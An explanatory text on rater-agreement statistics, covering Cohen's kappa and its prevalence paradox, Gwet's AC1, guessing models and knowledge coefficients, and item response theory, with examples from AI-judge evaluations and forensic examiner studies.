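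Kappa's defenders are right that flags become less reliable when inaccurate sentences are rare. When half the sentences in the sample are inaccurate, one rater also flags 82% of the sentences the other flags. When only 5% are inaccurate, that share falls to 36%, because most flags are now false alarms. The low kappa is therefore a fair warning to an organisation that wants to act on the flags.

The example also raises doubts about fixed pass marks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers an AI rater reliable if its kappa with human raters is above 0.6 and its raw agreement with them is above 80% on a representative sample. If one rater in the example were an AI and the other a person, the AI would pass on the balanced sample and fail on the unbalanced one. Many of the mistakes organisations want a rater to catch are rare, so a sample that represents ordinary work could disqualify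 a competent rater.

Researchers who can control the mix of cases can avoid the drop by balancing positive and negative ones, as *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page, advises. This is sensible for testing whether raters can tell the two apart at all, but the resulting kappa would be too optimistic for work in which only 5% of sentences are inaccurate.

### What AC1 measures

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make the strongest case against replacing kappa with AC1. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 items positive and 10 negative. They can disagree on at most 20 items, so agreement can't fall below 80%. At that minimum, they never agree that an item is negative. Kappa is then −0.11, and AC1 is 0.76.

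Vach and Gerke also consider two raters whose verdicts are unrelated. If each calls a random 90% of items positive, they will agree on 82% by luck. Kappa is 0 by construction, but AC1 is 0.78, and it would be 0.98 if each rater called 99% positive. AC1 is this high because its chance term, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent raters who each call a proportion p of items positive will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke find counterintuitive.

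If there are other grounds for believing that the raters know what they are doing, a supporter of AC1 can reasonably reply that these cases are artificial, because real raters rarely give verdicts at random. But researchers usually calculate a chance-corrected coefficient to find out whether the raters know what they are doing, and AC1 is of little help with that when one verdict is rare. As one verdict comes to dominate, AC1's chance term approaches zero and AC1 approaches raw agreement, so it makes the smallest correction in the samples where raters can most easily agree by luck.

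Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. The lopsided sample shows why. If it had contained three sentences that C and D both called inaccurate instead of five, and two more that both called accurate, raw agreement would still be 85%. Kappa would fall from 0.32 to 0.21, while AC1 would rise by less than 0.01. Kappa is a poor basis for appointing a rater if two sentences in a hundred can change it by a third. But AC1 is steady largely because the few "inaccurate" verdicts affect it so little, and those verdicts may be the reason for having a rater.

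Gwet also claimed that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that bias means distance from a true value, and that Gwet defined the true value within the same framework he used to derive AC1, so it is not surprising that AC1 comes closer to it than kappa does. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use, with its own verbal scale. The Landis and Koch bands are unsuitable for AC1 because it is nearly always higher than kappa, and often much higher.

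Kappa's defenders seem to have the stronger case when the question is whether verdicts distinguish between items, but its critics have shown that kappa is easy to misread and can be very unstable. If the question is only how often two raters will give the same answer in ordinary work, raw agreement measures that directly, and it isn't clear what AC1 adds.

### Six AI raters judge whether answers are safe

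Raw and chance-corrected agreement differ widely in some recent tests of AI raters. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge a chatbot's responses to 356 requests. Of these, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The raters answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe and whether the chatbot had refused to help. The researchers repeated the test with translations into five other languages. They had no reference labels, so the results measure agreement between raters, not correctness.

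| English responses | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? (advice and decisions) | 74% | −0.04 |
| Is the response safe? (violence and crime) | 92% | 0.60 |
| Did the chatbot refuse? (advice and decisions) | 99.8% | 0.40 |

On the safety of advice, the raters agreed about three quarters of the time, and alpha was slightly below zero. Results were similar in the other languages. In Arabic, for example, agreement was 79% and alpha was −0.01. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the raw figures mostly reflect how often the raters gave the dominant answer, "safe". They also warn that a skewed mix of verdicts can lower alpha even when raters often agree.

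The raters disagreed about which advice was safe, and the rarity of one verdict, which causes the kappa paradox, can't fully explain the near-zero alpha. The published agreement and alpha values imply a chance level of about 75% for the safety of advice and about 80% for the safety of responses on violence and crime. The verdicts were therefore at least as lopsided for violence and crime, yet alpha there reached 0.60.

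One of the six, Claude Haiku 4.5, probably caused much of this. It judged most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the others mostly judged it safe. In a simplified case where five raters call every response safe and a sixth calls every response unsafe, two thirds of rater pairs agree on each response, but alpha is about −0.2. Alpha should be low here, because no rater distinguishes one response from another. But the low value doesn't show that a single rater applied a different rule, a problem an organisation could fix by writing a clearer rule.

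On the question about refusals, the raters agreed on more than 99% of the advice responses in every language, because the chatbot almost never refused. But alpha was 0.60 in Arabic and Hindi, 0.40 in English and 0.05 in Telugu. The English figures imply that only a handful of roughly 1,800 verdicts recorded a refusal, so the differences in alpha between languages may mean very little.

In a larger test of 21 AI raters, reported in *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) similarly found that exact-match agreement, which does not correct for chance, overstated how well the raters could discriminate.

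### What to report

A single coefficient leaves out too much to judge a rater by. With two verdicts, the full table has only four counts, and readers can calculate every coefficient in this section from them. The table also shows in which direction the raters disagree. In the lopsided sample, C accepted 10 sentences that D rejected, and D accepted 5 that C rejected. Swapping these two counts would make D the more lenient rater, but raw agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 would stay the same.

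Researchers should report both raters' marginals, since they show whether a verdict was rare and whether one rater gave it more often than the other. If a rater gave every item the same verdict, kappa is uninformative and some correlations are undefined. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend marking such results as not available and giving the counts, instead of dropping them or recording a zero.

Reporting more than one coefficient is useful only if the coefficients can differ. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at 24 recent papers on AI raters and found that researchers rarely explained their choice of statistics. They also show that five common measures (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient) are equal when there are only two possible verdicts, so quoting three of them adds no corroboration. Reporting kappa with phi is more informative because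 the gap between them reflects the mismatch between the raters' marginals. Comparing kappa with AC1 or Brennan–Prediger shows how much the result depends on the model of chance. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one, and treating the others as checks.

They also recommend reporting agreement separately for each verdict, and explain that the value of shared negatives depends on the task. If raters tick which animals they see in the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck, adding forty irrelevant animals to the list will raise their agreement without making them better at the task. On an aircraft inspection checklist, by contrast, most boxes should stay empty, and agreement that a defect is absent can be as valuable as agreement that it is present.

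The treatment of unsure answers also changes the result. Rao and Callison-Burch give a table of 100 verdicts in which a person and an AI rater could each answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". Dropping every item on which either was unsure gives 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Counting "cannot assess" as "unmet" gives 70% and 0.39, and keeping it as a third verdict gives 60% and 0.37. The method of combining results across criteria can matter even more. In another of their examples, kappa is 0.9 on a common criterion and 0.2 on a rare one. The plain average is 0.55, but pooling all the decisions gives about 0.85, which nearly hides the low kappa on the rare criterion.

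Each coefficient also needs a margin of error, and some common methods of calculating one are wrong. Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that researchers routinely use a variance formula for Fleiss' kappa that is invalid for confidence intervals. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap, which resamples the data at random many times and measures how much the coefficient varies. If each item produces several verdicts, the bootstrap should resample whole items, because a single misunderstanding can affect all the verdicts on an item.

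For C and D's lopsided sample, a short report could give the four counts, marginals of 90% and 85%, a kappa of 0.32 and an AC1 of 0.81. A reader who cares mainly about inaccurate sentences could then see that the raters flagged 20 sentences between them, but that both flagged only 5 of them.

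## Does correcting for chance reveal skill on hard items?

Raters agree by chance mainly on items they can't judge. Whether correcting for this agreement reveals their skill on hard items depends on when and how they guess. A *guessing model* makes this explicit by assuming that a rater either knows an item's category or guesses it. Several agreement coefficients can be derived from such models. Under one of the simplest, kappa estimates the share of easy items in the sample rather than raters' skill on the hard ones.

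### Textbook cases

Grove and colleagues described the idea in a 1981 discussion of how clinicians make diagnoses. They suggested that clinicians classify textbook cases with little or no error and may guess on the rest. However, nobody knows which cases belong to which group.

Mikel Aickin built a statistic on this distinction in 1990. His *alpha*, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, is the share of all items that two raters classify identically for a reason rather than by chance. He assumed that the raters always agree on easy items and guess independently on hard ones, each with their own tendency to favour certain verdicts. Alpha has the same general form as kappa, but it uses only the hard items to calculate chance agreement, while kappa uses all of them.

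Aickin's method finds alpha by repeated estimation. It starts from the raters' overall marginals, so the first value of alpha equals kappa. It uses that value to estimate how the raters split their verdicts on the hard items, calculates a new alpha from that estimate, and repeats both steps until alpha settles. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a book chapter by Gwet, gives an example in which two clinicians sorted 100 patients with back pain into three syndromes and agreed on 65. They gave the most common diagnosis to 67% and 63% of all patients, but to an estimated 60% and 53% of the hard ones. Guesses spread more evenly across the syndromes match less often by chance, so chance agreement drops from 0.48 to 0.41. Kappa is 0.32, while alpha is 0.40, meaning that about 40 of the 100 patients were textbook cases if Aickin's assumptions hold.

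Gwet's AC1 starts from the same distinction but allows different items to be hard for different raters. Alpha divides the number of items on which the raters agree for a reason by the total number of items, while AC1 first subtracts the items on which they agreed by luck from the total. This usually makes AC1 higher than alpha, and for the two clinicians it is 0.53.

To remove the lucky agreements, Gwet estimates how often raters guess, based on how evenly they spread their verdicts. With two possible verdicts, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that receive one of them. If every item receives the same verdict, the estimate is zero, which Gwet justifies in the AgreeStat chapter by arguing that such raters must know what they are doing. If the verdicts are evenly split, the estimate is 100%. Raters A and B split their verdicts evenly, so the formula implies that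 they guessed on every item, although nine in ten of the items are easy and A is right on 99% of those. Inferring guessing from the spread of verdicts seems to be the weakest step in the argument for AC1, because competent raters will also produce an even split whenever the two categories are equally common.

### The probability that both raters know

*Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients* (Moss, 2023) combines these models into one general model. The general model applies only to items that have a true category, which excludes film reviews, for example. Each rater has some probability of knowing an item's category, which may vary between raters and items. A rater who doesn't know the category guesses at random, possibly with some categories more likely than others.

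The *knowledge coefficient* is the probability that two raters agree because both know the answer. Suppose one rater knows 90% of the items and another knows 80%. If whether one knows an item is unrelated to whether the other does, the coefficient is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the first rater knows every item the second knows, it is 0.80. With more than two raters, Moss averages over all pairs.

Verdicts don't show whether a rater knew the answer or guessed, so estimating the knowledge coefficient requires assumptions about the guesses. Moss proves that the Brennan–Prediger coefficient equals the knowledge coefficient if every rater guesses evenly among the possible verdicts. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas equal it if every rater guesses the categories in proportion to their true shares. Neither result requires the raters to be equally skilled. Aickin's alpha is the knowledge coefficient for two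 raters who know exactly the same items. AC1 is not a knowledge coefficient, even though Gwet derived it from a similar model.

If the guesses follow some other pattern, kappa can be too low or too high. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, considers a rater who judges the same items twice and is certain about 70% of them, calling 20% of all the items positive and 50% negative. If the rater tosses a fair coin for the remaining 30%, the kappa between the two readings is 0.67. If the rater instead calls one in six of them positive, kappa is 0.78, although the rater is still certain about 70% of the items.

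When there are two possible verdicts, estimating how a rater guesses requires at least three readings of each item. In Guggenmoos-Holzmann's example, a pathologist examined 70 prostate biopsies for cancer three times, and kappa was 0.79. The assumption behind kappa did not fit the data, and a model that allowed the guesses to follow their own pattern put the share of biopsies that the pathologist judged systematically at 0.65. That estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.20.

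Moss tested the coefficients in simulations that violated their assumptions. Where the distribution of true categories differed most from the distribution of raters' guesses, kappa was off from the knowledge coefficient by more than 0.3 on average, and Brennan–Prediger by less than 0.04. Moss recommends reporting Brennan–Prediger alongside kappa. But Brennan–Prediger can be high even when a rater has not demonstrated any knowledge. It would be 0.80 for the two clinicians with a kappa of 0, one of whom never diagnosed a disorder.

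### When kappa estimates the share of easy items

Researchers who build test sets for language software often keep the items on which their raters agree and treat the shared verdicts as correct. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, asked how many of those verdicts are shared only by chance. In their very simple model, a sample has *e* easy items, on which the raters always agree, and *h* hard ones. On each hard item, every rater independently picks one of two verdicts at random, with probabilities that match the proportions of those verdicts among the easy items.

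Let *q* be the probability that two tosses give the same verdict. The raters are then expected to agree on all *e* easy items and on *qh* of the hard ones:

observed agreement = (e + qh) / (e + h)

The coins follow the overall proportions of the verdicts, so *q* is also the chance agreement that kappa subtracts. The excess over chance is:

(e + qh) / (e + h) − q = e(1 − q) / (e + h)

Dividing by the largest possible excess, 1 − q, gives:

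kappa = e / (e + h)

Under these assumptions, kappa estimates the share of items that are easy. It can't measure skill on the hard items because, in this model, the raters have none.

This result can be used to estimate how much of a reference set consists of hard items on which the raters agreed by luck. Suppose that two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items and that the verdicts are equally common. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.8, which researchers usually consider high. It implies that 800 items are easy and 200 are hard. If the raters judge hard items by flipping fair coins, they match half the time, so they disagreed on 100 of the hard items and agreed on the other 100 by luck. Those 100 items make up 11% of the agreed set, but Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate, with 95% confidence, that the share could be as high as 13.8%. To bring this limit down to 5%, the raters could disagree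 on only 33 of the 1,000 items, for a kappa of 0.93.

With more raters, a dataset can have a lower kappa but a cleaner agreed set. In another of their cases, five raters judge 1,000 items and are unanimous on 660. Kappa is most likely about 0.64, just below the 0.67 that researchers in the field often require. But five raters guessing at random between two labels would all agree on only about one item in 16, so few of the unanimous verdicts are due to luck. The best estimate of that share is 3.5%, with an upper limit of 5% at 95% confidence. A team that discarded the dataset because of its kappa would lose a better reference set than the one with a kappa of 0.8. Even a third rater helps considerably. If 800 of the items are easy, three raters will most likely agree on 850, of which at most 7.7% are due to luck.

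Lucky agreements also make it harder to compare candidates. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman imagine two algorithms that are equally good on easy items, scored on 900 agreed items of which 125 are coin tosses. Under a cautious bound, luck alone could put one algorithm ahead by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the set. The usual normal approximation reduces this to about 16, which is still a large lead.

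They recommend leaving hard items out of such test sets because linguists can't determine the correct label with current theories. These items are ambiguous, but the researchers accept that a difficult medical case presumably has a true diagnosis. If a hospital removed difficult cases from its reference set, the set could no longer test skill on hard items.

### Kappa for Raters A and B

The experts in the running example are always right, so the knowledge coefficient between a rater and the experts is the share of items that the rater knows. Rater A's 99% accuracy on easy items is what we would expect if A knows 98% of them and guesses on the other 2%, getting half of those right. A knows none of the hard items, so A knows 882 of the 1,000 items in total. B knows 92% of the easy items (828) and 50% of the hard ones (50), for a total of 878.

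These totals match the kappas of 0.882 and 0.878, so the correction has removed the lucky matches as intended. As long as the two verdicts are equally common among the easy items and among the hard ones, and the raters use them equally often in both groups, kappa can be written in the same way as raw agreement:

kappa = (1 − s) × (2E − 1) + s × (2H − 1)

Here s is again the share of hard items, and E and H are the rater's accuracy on easy and hard items. The correction rescales each accuracy so that guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5, but it does not change the weights, so kappa depends on the mix of items as raw agreement does.

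| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample, 10% hard | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| New sample, 50% hard | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Hard items only | 0 | 0.50 |

Kappa describes skill on hard items well in the bottom row, where A guesses and scores zero. But calculating that row requires knowing which items are hard, and correcting for chance doesn't identify them.

The middle row also shows how the easy-share interpretation can fail. A's kappa of 0.49 is close to the true share of easy items, 50%, because A fits the model well: it makes almost no errors on easy items and purely guesses on hard ones. B's kappa of 0.71 would suggest that 71% of the items are easy. B is right on three quarters of the hard items, but the model assumes guessing on hard items, so B's extra correct verdicts inflate the estimated share of easy ones.

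A single kappa therefore can't separate the number of hard items from the rater's skill on them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten studies that calculated kappa between AI raters and human experts, and the median was 0.78. If two verdicts are equally common and the expert labels are correct, a rater could reach 0.78 by being perfect on 78% of the items and guessing on the other 22%. A rater could also reach 0.78 if 44% of the items were hard, by getting three quarters of those right and all the others right.

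A few difficult items can also be the main reason that one group of raters has a higher agreement score than another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three language models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Krippendorff's alpha was about twice as high among the models as among the examiners. Three of the answers depended on a point that the regulations did not cover. Without those three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The models' closer agreement on the three answers is not evidence that they graded them better.

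Some researchers ask only whether agreement exceeds chance. This is a very weak test, which Rater A would pass easily despite knowing none of the hard items. In a study by the Ames Laboratory for the FBI, firearms examiners compared sets of bullets and later examined the same sets again. When the bullets came from different guns, the examiners repeated their earlier conclusion on 64.7% of the sets. The laboratory's report treated repeatability as satisfactory because agreement generally exceeded the chance level. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, argue that the comparison with chance suggests repeatability was unsatisfactory. The pooled counts for the different-gun sets give a kappa of about 0.51, so under a guessing model the examiners had a settled view of only about half of those sets. The study used guns and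 ammunition that were harder to compare than those in ordinary casework, so the same examiners might well have a higher kappa at work.

### How well the assumptions hold

In *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset* (2010), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman tested their own assumption that raters make no errors on easy items, and found evidence against it. They used 800 pairs of sentences and asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether the second sentence followed from the first. They collected 20 verdicts on each pair, from 441 raters in all. A model in which every pair leaned clearly towards "yes" or "no" did not fit the verdicts. The fit was good once they added a third group, about 20% of the pairs, for which "yes" and "no" were almost equally likely. On the clearer pairs, raters were still wrong about 10% of the time when the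 answer was "yes" and 20% of the time when it was "no".

Errors of this size can badly distort the estimated share of easy items. Suppose 800 of 1,000 items are easy, two raters each make independent errors on 10% of them, and both guess on the other 200. They will disagree on 144 easy items and 100 hard ones, which gives a kappa of 0.51. The simple model would count only about half of the items as easy, when the true share is 80%.

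The study gives some support to the idea of just two grades of difficulty, since a single hard group was enough to fit the data. However, each fit used only ten verdicts per pair, which may be too few to reveal finer grades. Verdicts that resemble coin flips also don't prove that individual raters were guessing. If half of the raters had known the answer and the other half had been misled, the verdicts on a pair would have split in much the same way. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman ruled out differences between raters as the only explanation, but such differences could still be part of it. Better evidence of guessing comes from their earlier work on metaphor, in which some raters retracted their own verdicts when they looked at the items again four to eight weeks later.

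Some of the pairs in the hard group were probably ambiguous. One text described Saudi Arabia as the world's biggest oil producer, and the raters had to decide whether it followed that the country was the biggest exporter. Experts marked this as true, but many online raters had doubts, which seems reasonable because the biggest producer might use much of its own oil.

Aickin's assumption that both raters find the same items hard is especially doubtful when one is a person and the other an AI system. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared human and AI raters of text summaries and found that, after adjusting for summary quality and rater severity, the items that were difficult for each group overlapped only partly. A summary's consistency with its source tended to be harder for the AI raters to judge, and its coherence harder for people.

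The simple model also assumes that raters guess independently. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues point out in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) that earlier simulations of agreement statistics all treated raters as independent, although shared training or features of an item can correlate their decisions. Suppose that two raters know 800 of 1,000 items, and that their guesses on the other 200 match 75% of the time instead of 50%. They then disagree on 50 items instead of 100, and kappa rises from 0.8 to 0.9 although neither rater knows any more. The simple model would attribute 50 of the 950 agreements to luck, when the true number is 150.

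Moss's general model relaxes two of these assumptions. The probability that a rater knows the answer can take any value and can differ from item to item, so items can have many grades of difficulty, and a rater can make mistakes on easy ones. Raters can also differ in skill and find different items hard. But guesses must still be independent, and their pattern can't depend on the item. The model therefore can't represent an item whose wording draws most raters to the same wrong answer. The theorem linking the model to kappa and Brennan–Prediger also requires that whether a rater knows the answer be unrelated to the item's true category. Moss concedes that this is often unrealistic, since Down syndrome is easier to diagnose than ADHD.

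Moss also keeps the assumption that a rater either knows the answer or guesses. Moss considers a model with degrees of belief more realistic, in which a doctor, for example, may be 70% sure of one diagnosis and 20% sure of another. But very different combinations of belief and guesswork could produce the same verdicts, so researchers could not tell from the data which combination is correct.

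## How does item response theory separate skill from difficulty?

Item response theory starts from the full table of verdicts, whereas kappa uses only totals. Each rater has a row and each item a column, with a 1 where the verdict matches the reference label and a 0 where it doesn't. The rows show which raters are right more often, and the columns show which items most raters get wrong. From these patterns, a model estimates an ability for each rater and a difficulty for each item on the same scale.

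Psychometricians developed these models for exams, so here the rater takes the place of the student. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, applied them to fingerprint examiners, who decide whether a crime-scene print and a known person's print have the same source. The data came from an FBI study in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 of 744 pairs of prints with known answers.

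Scoring every verdict as right or wrong doesn't distinguish false matches from missed matches. One examiner who had wrongly declared a match still received a fairly high ability estimate, because they rarely missed true matches. A court would probably care more about the false match than about how rarely the examiner missed true ones.

Researchers also use item response theory with the roles swapped. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats the AI rater as the exam and the work it judges as the student. Models of rater severity are similar, since researchers use them to measure the work fairly despite differences between raters.

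### The Rasch model

The simplest model is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Let θ be a rater's ability and b an item's difficulty. The probability of a correct verdict depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of a correct verdict is θ − b. The unit of this scale is the *logit*, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A rater whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right half the time, a rater one logit above the difficulty is right 73% of the time, and a rater three logits above it is right 95% of the time. An extra logit of ability therefore adds 23 percentage points to accuracy when the rater's ability equals the item's difficulty, but only 3 points when it is already three logits higher.

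The scale has no natural zero. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities. Researchers therefore have to choose the zero by convention, usually by setting either the average difficulty or the average ability to zero. An ability of 1.2 means little unless the reader knows which items or raters define that zero.

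### Discrimination and guessing

In the Rasch model, accuracy rises equally steeply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model gives each item its own *discrimination*, a, which sets how steep the rise is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A rater whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty is right 88% of the time if the item's discrimination, a, is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. When discrimination is low, getting the item right may depend on something other than the ability being measured, such as luck or knowing an obscure fact.

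Discrimination often varies considerably between items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Within every benchmark, discrimination varied roughly tenfold across items, and statistical tests rejected the assumption that it was equal.

When items differ in discrimination, one item can be harder than another for weak raters but easier for strong ones, so comparisons between items depend on who judges them. Many supporters of the Rasch model would therefore rather repair or remove the items that don't fit than abandon the model. That is reasonable for an exam board, which can write new questions, but an organisation can't remove cases from its daily work just because they fit a model badly.

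Neither model allows for guessing. Both imply that a very weak rater will get almost every hard item wrong, even when there are only two possible verdicts. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With two equally likely verdicts, c is one half, and accuracy on a matched item rises from 50% to 75%:

| Ability minus difficulty, in logits | Rasch model | Same model with a floor of one half |
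|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 56% |
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 73% | 87% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% |

Estimating the floor from the data "can wreak havoc" with the accuracy of the difficulty estimates, according to *Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory*, a report from the Educational Testing Service. This happens because only raters far below an item's difficulty reveal its floor, and there may be few of them. When Land and Bikel estimated the abilities of 114 AI models, they fixed the floor at the chance rate, which is one half for choices between two answers and one quarter for choices among four. That is a sensible default, but they note that the true floor can be lower if a wrong answer is especially attractive.

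### What the models assume

All three models describe a rater by a single number. They therefore assume *unidimensionality*, meaning that a rater who is better at one kind of item should be better at the others too. Land and Bikel found modest departures from this assumption among reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would. The reward models did better than their own average on benchmarks of human preference and worse on factual questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a more serious failure in their eight benchmarks, where a single factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities and three factors explained 77%.

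The models also assume *local independence*, meaning that among raters of the same ability, those who misjudge one item are no more likely to misjudge another. Sentences from the same chatbot answer can easily violate this, since a rater who misunderstands the answer may misjudge several of them. The model then counts one misunderstanding as several independent pieces of evidence, so the ability estimate looks more precise than it is. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) write in their review of the field, *Item Response Theory*, that a second ability left out of the model can cause the same kind of dependence. Researchers look for it by checking whether responses to groups of items are still correlated after the model has accounted for ability.

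Raters should also be independent of one another, which is doubtful for AI raters built from similar data. Land and Bikel chose their models so that no two had right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, so some models still shared many mistakes, and the 114 models probably provide less evidence about an item than 114 unrelated raters would.

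### Estimating ability and difficulty from the same table

Neither the raters' abilities nor the items' difficulties are known in advance, but the Rasch model can compare the difficulty of two items without estimating anyone's ability. Suppose that 60 raters judged the same two items and each got exactly one right. For 45 of them it was the first item, and for 15 it was the second. Under the model, the odds that it was the first are e^(b₂ − b₁), whatever the rater's ability, where b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties of the two items. The observed odds are 3 to 1, so the second item is about 1.1 logits harder (the natural logarithm of 3).

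*Conditional maximum likelihood* extends this calculation to any number of items by comparing raters who have the same total score. It works only for the Rasch family, because those are the only models in which the total score contains all the information about ability in the verdicts.

*Joint maximum likelihood* finds the abilities and difficulties that together make the observed table most probable. It is fast and works for all the models, but it can be badly biased. In the two-item example, it places each of the 60 raters halfway between the two difficulties. Each rater must be 1.1 logits from each item to reproduce odds of 3 to 1, so the estimated gap between the items is 2.2 logits, twice what it should be. Adding items reduces this bias, but adding raters doesn't, because each new rater brings another unknown ability.

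In *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017), Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should stop dismissing joint maximum likelihood estimation as inconsistent, because its estimates approach the true values when there are many test-takers and many items. Its accuracy depends on whichever number is smaller, so this defence is of limited use for rating studies, which often have few raters. The Rasch model treats raters and items symmetrically, so with two raters and thousands of items, joint estimation would estimate the gap between the raters' abilities at twice its true size.

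*Marginal maximum likelihood*, the most common method today, treats the raters as a sample from a population, usually one whose abilities follow a bell curve. It estimates the difficulties by averaging over that curve, and then estimates each rater's ability with the difficulties held fixed. Researchers can check whether the curve is realistic when they have hundreds of students, but with a dozen raters they mostly have to assume that it is.

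*Bayesian methods* start with a prior distribution for every unknown and produce a range of plausible values for each. The prior also keeps the ability estimate finite for a rater with a perfect score. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate in that case, because a higher ability always fits the verdicts better. Luby and colleagues used a Bayesian Rasch model for the fingerprint examiners. Priors can also share information between items, as in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), so that the estimates for items with little data draw on data from the others. The fewer verdicts an item has, the more its estimated difficulty reflects the prior.

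### Comparing raters who judged different items

Because ability and difficulty are separate numbers, raters can be compared even if they judged different items, as long as the sets are linked. Suppose one rater is right on 88% of a first batch and another is right on 82% of a second. A third rater judged both batches and was right on 95% of the first and 73% of the second. In logits, the third rater's accuracy fell from 2.9 to 1.0. If the items within each batch are treated as equally difficult, the second batch is about 1.9 logits harder, which is enough to place the second rater's ability above the first's despite the lower score.

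If the difficulty of the first batch is set to zero, the first rater's ability is 2.0 logits and the second rater's is 1.5 plus 1.9, or 3.4. The second rater is therefore better despite having the lower percentage, and the model predicts that this rater would have been right on about 97% of the first batch.

In practice, the estimation method makes all such comparisons at once. Chen and colleagues note that marginal estimation automatically puts everything on one scale if the sets of items overlap enough. Shared items can provide the same link as shared raters. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, students took different exams but had answered the same pre-test questions, which anchored both groups to one scale. Without some overlap, or an assumption that the groups are equally able, the analysis cannot distinguish a hard batch of items from a weak rater.

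In the fingerprint data, Luby and colleagues found that examiners with raw scores between 94% and 96% differed substantially in estimated ability, because some had been given harder pairs than others. The estimates depend on how one treats the verdict "inconclusive", which made up 4,907 of 17,121 responses. Luby and colleagues treated these responses as missing at random, but examiners presumably used the verdict more often when they would otherwise have been wrong. The model adjusts for the difficulty of the pairs an examiner decided, but not for the examiner's choice to decide only when sure.

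A link also adds its own error. Linacre (2005), in *Standard Errors*, shows that the margin of error for a comparison across two forms of a test must include the uncertainty about where each form's zero lies. If a single rater provides the link, anything unusual about that rater affects every comparison.

### Few raters and many items

A school exam may have thousands of students and fifty questions. Rating studies usually have the opposite shape, and this changes which estimates one can trust. The standard error of a Rasch estimate is:

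standard error = 1 / √(sum of P(1 − P))

*Rules of Thumb Short Cuts Loose Ends* (2014) explains that the standard error of an item's difficulty comes from a sum over people, and that of a person's ability from a sum over items. Winsteps' *Standard errors*, a page in the manual for a Rasch analysis program, gives the example of an item that 100 people judge with 90% accuracy, whose difficulty has a standard error of 0.33 logits. With 12 raters the standard error would be 0.96, so a 95% interval would span almost four logits. A rater who judges 1,000 such items would have an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.11.

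Wright and Tennant (1996), in *Sample Size Again*, suggest using 200 people to estimate item difficulties to within half a logit with 99% confidence, and 30 for a pilot study. Few rating studies reach 200. The FBI study was large, but it collected only about 23 responses per pair of prints, or 16 excluding inconclusive ones.

With few raters, many items also have no usable difficulty estimate. If each of 12 raters has a 90% chance of being right, all 12 will be right on about 28% of items, and the maximum likelihood estimate of those items' difficulty is minus infinity. Even with 114 models, Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items (8% of the total) because every generative model in the study gave the same answer.

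Ability estimates can stay fairly stable even when difficulty estimates are noisy. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, re-estimated difficulties from groups of 30, 50 and 100 candidates. The difficulties were quite unstable, but no candidate's ability estimate changed by more than its standard error of 0.3 logits. When a rater judges many items, the errors in the items' difficulties largely cancel out.

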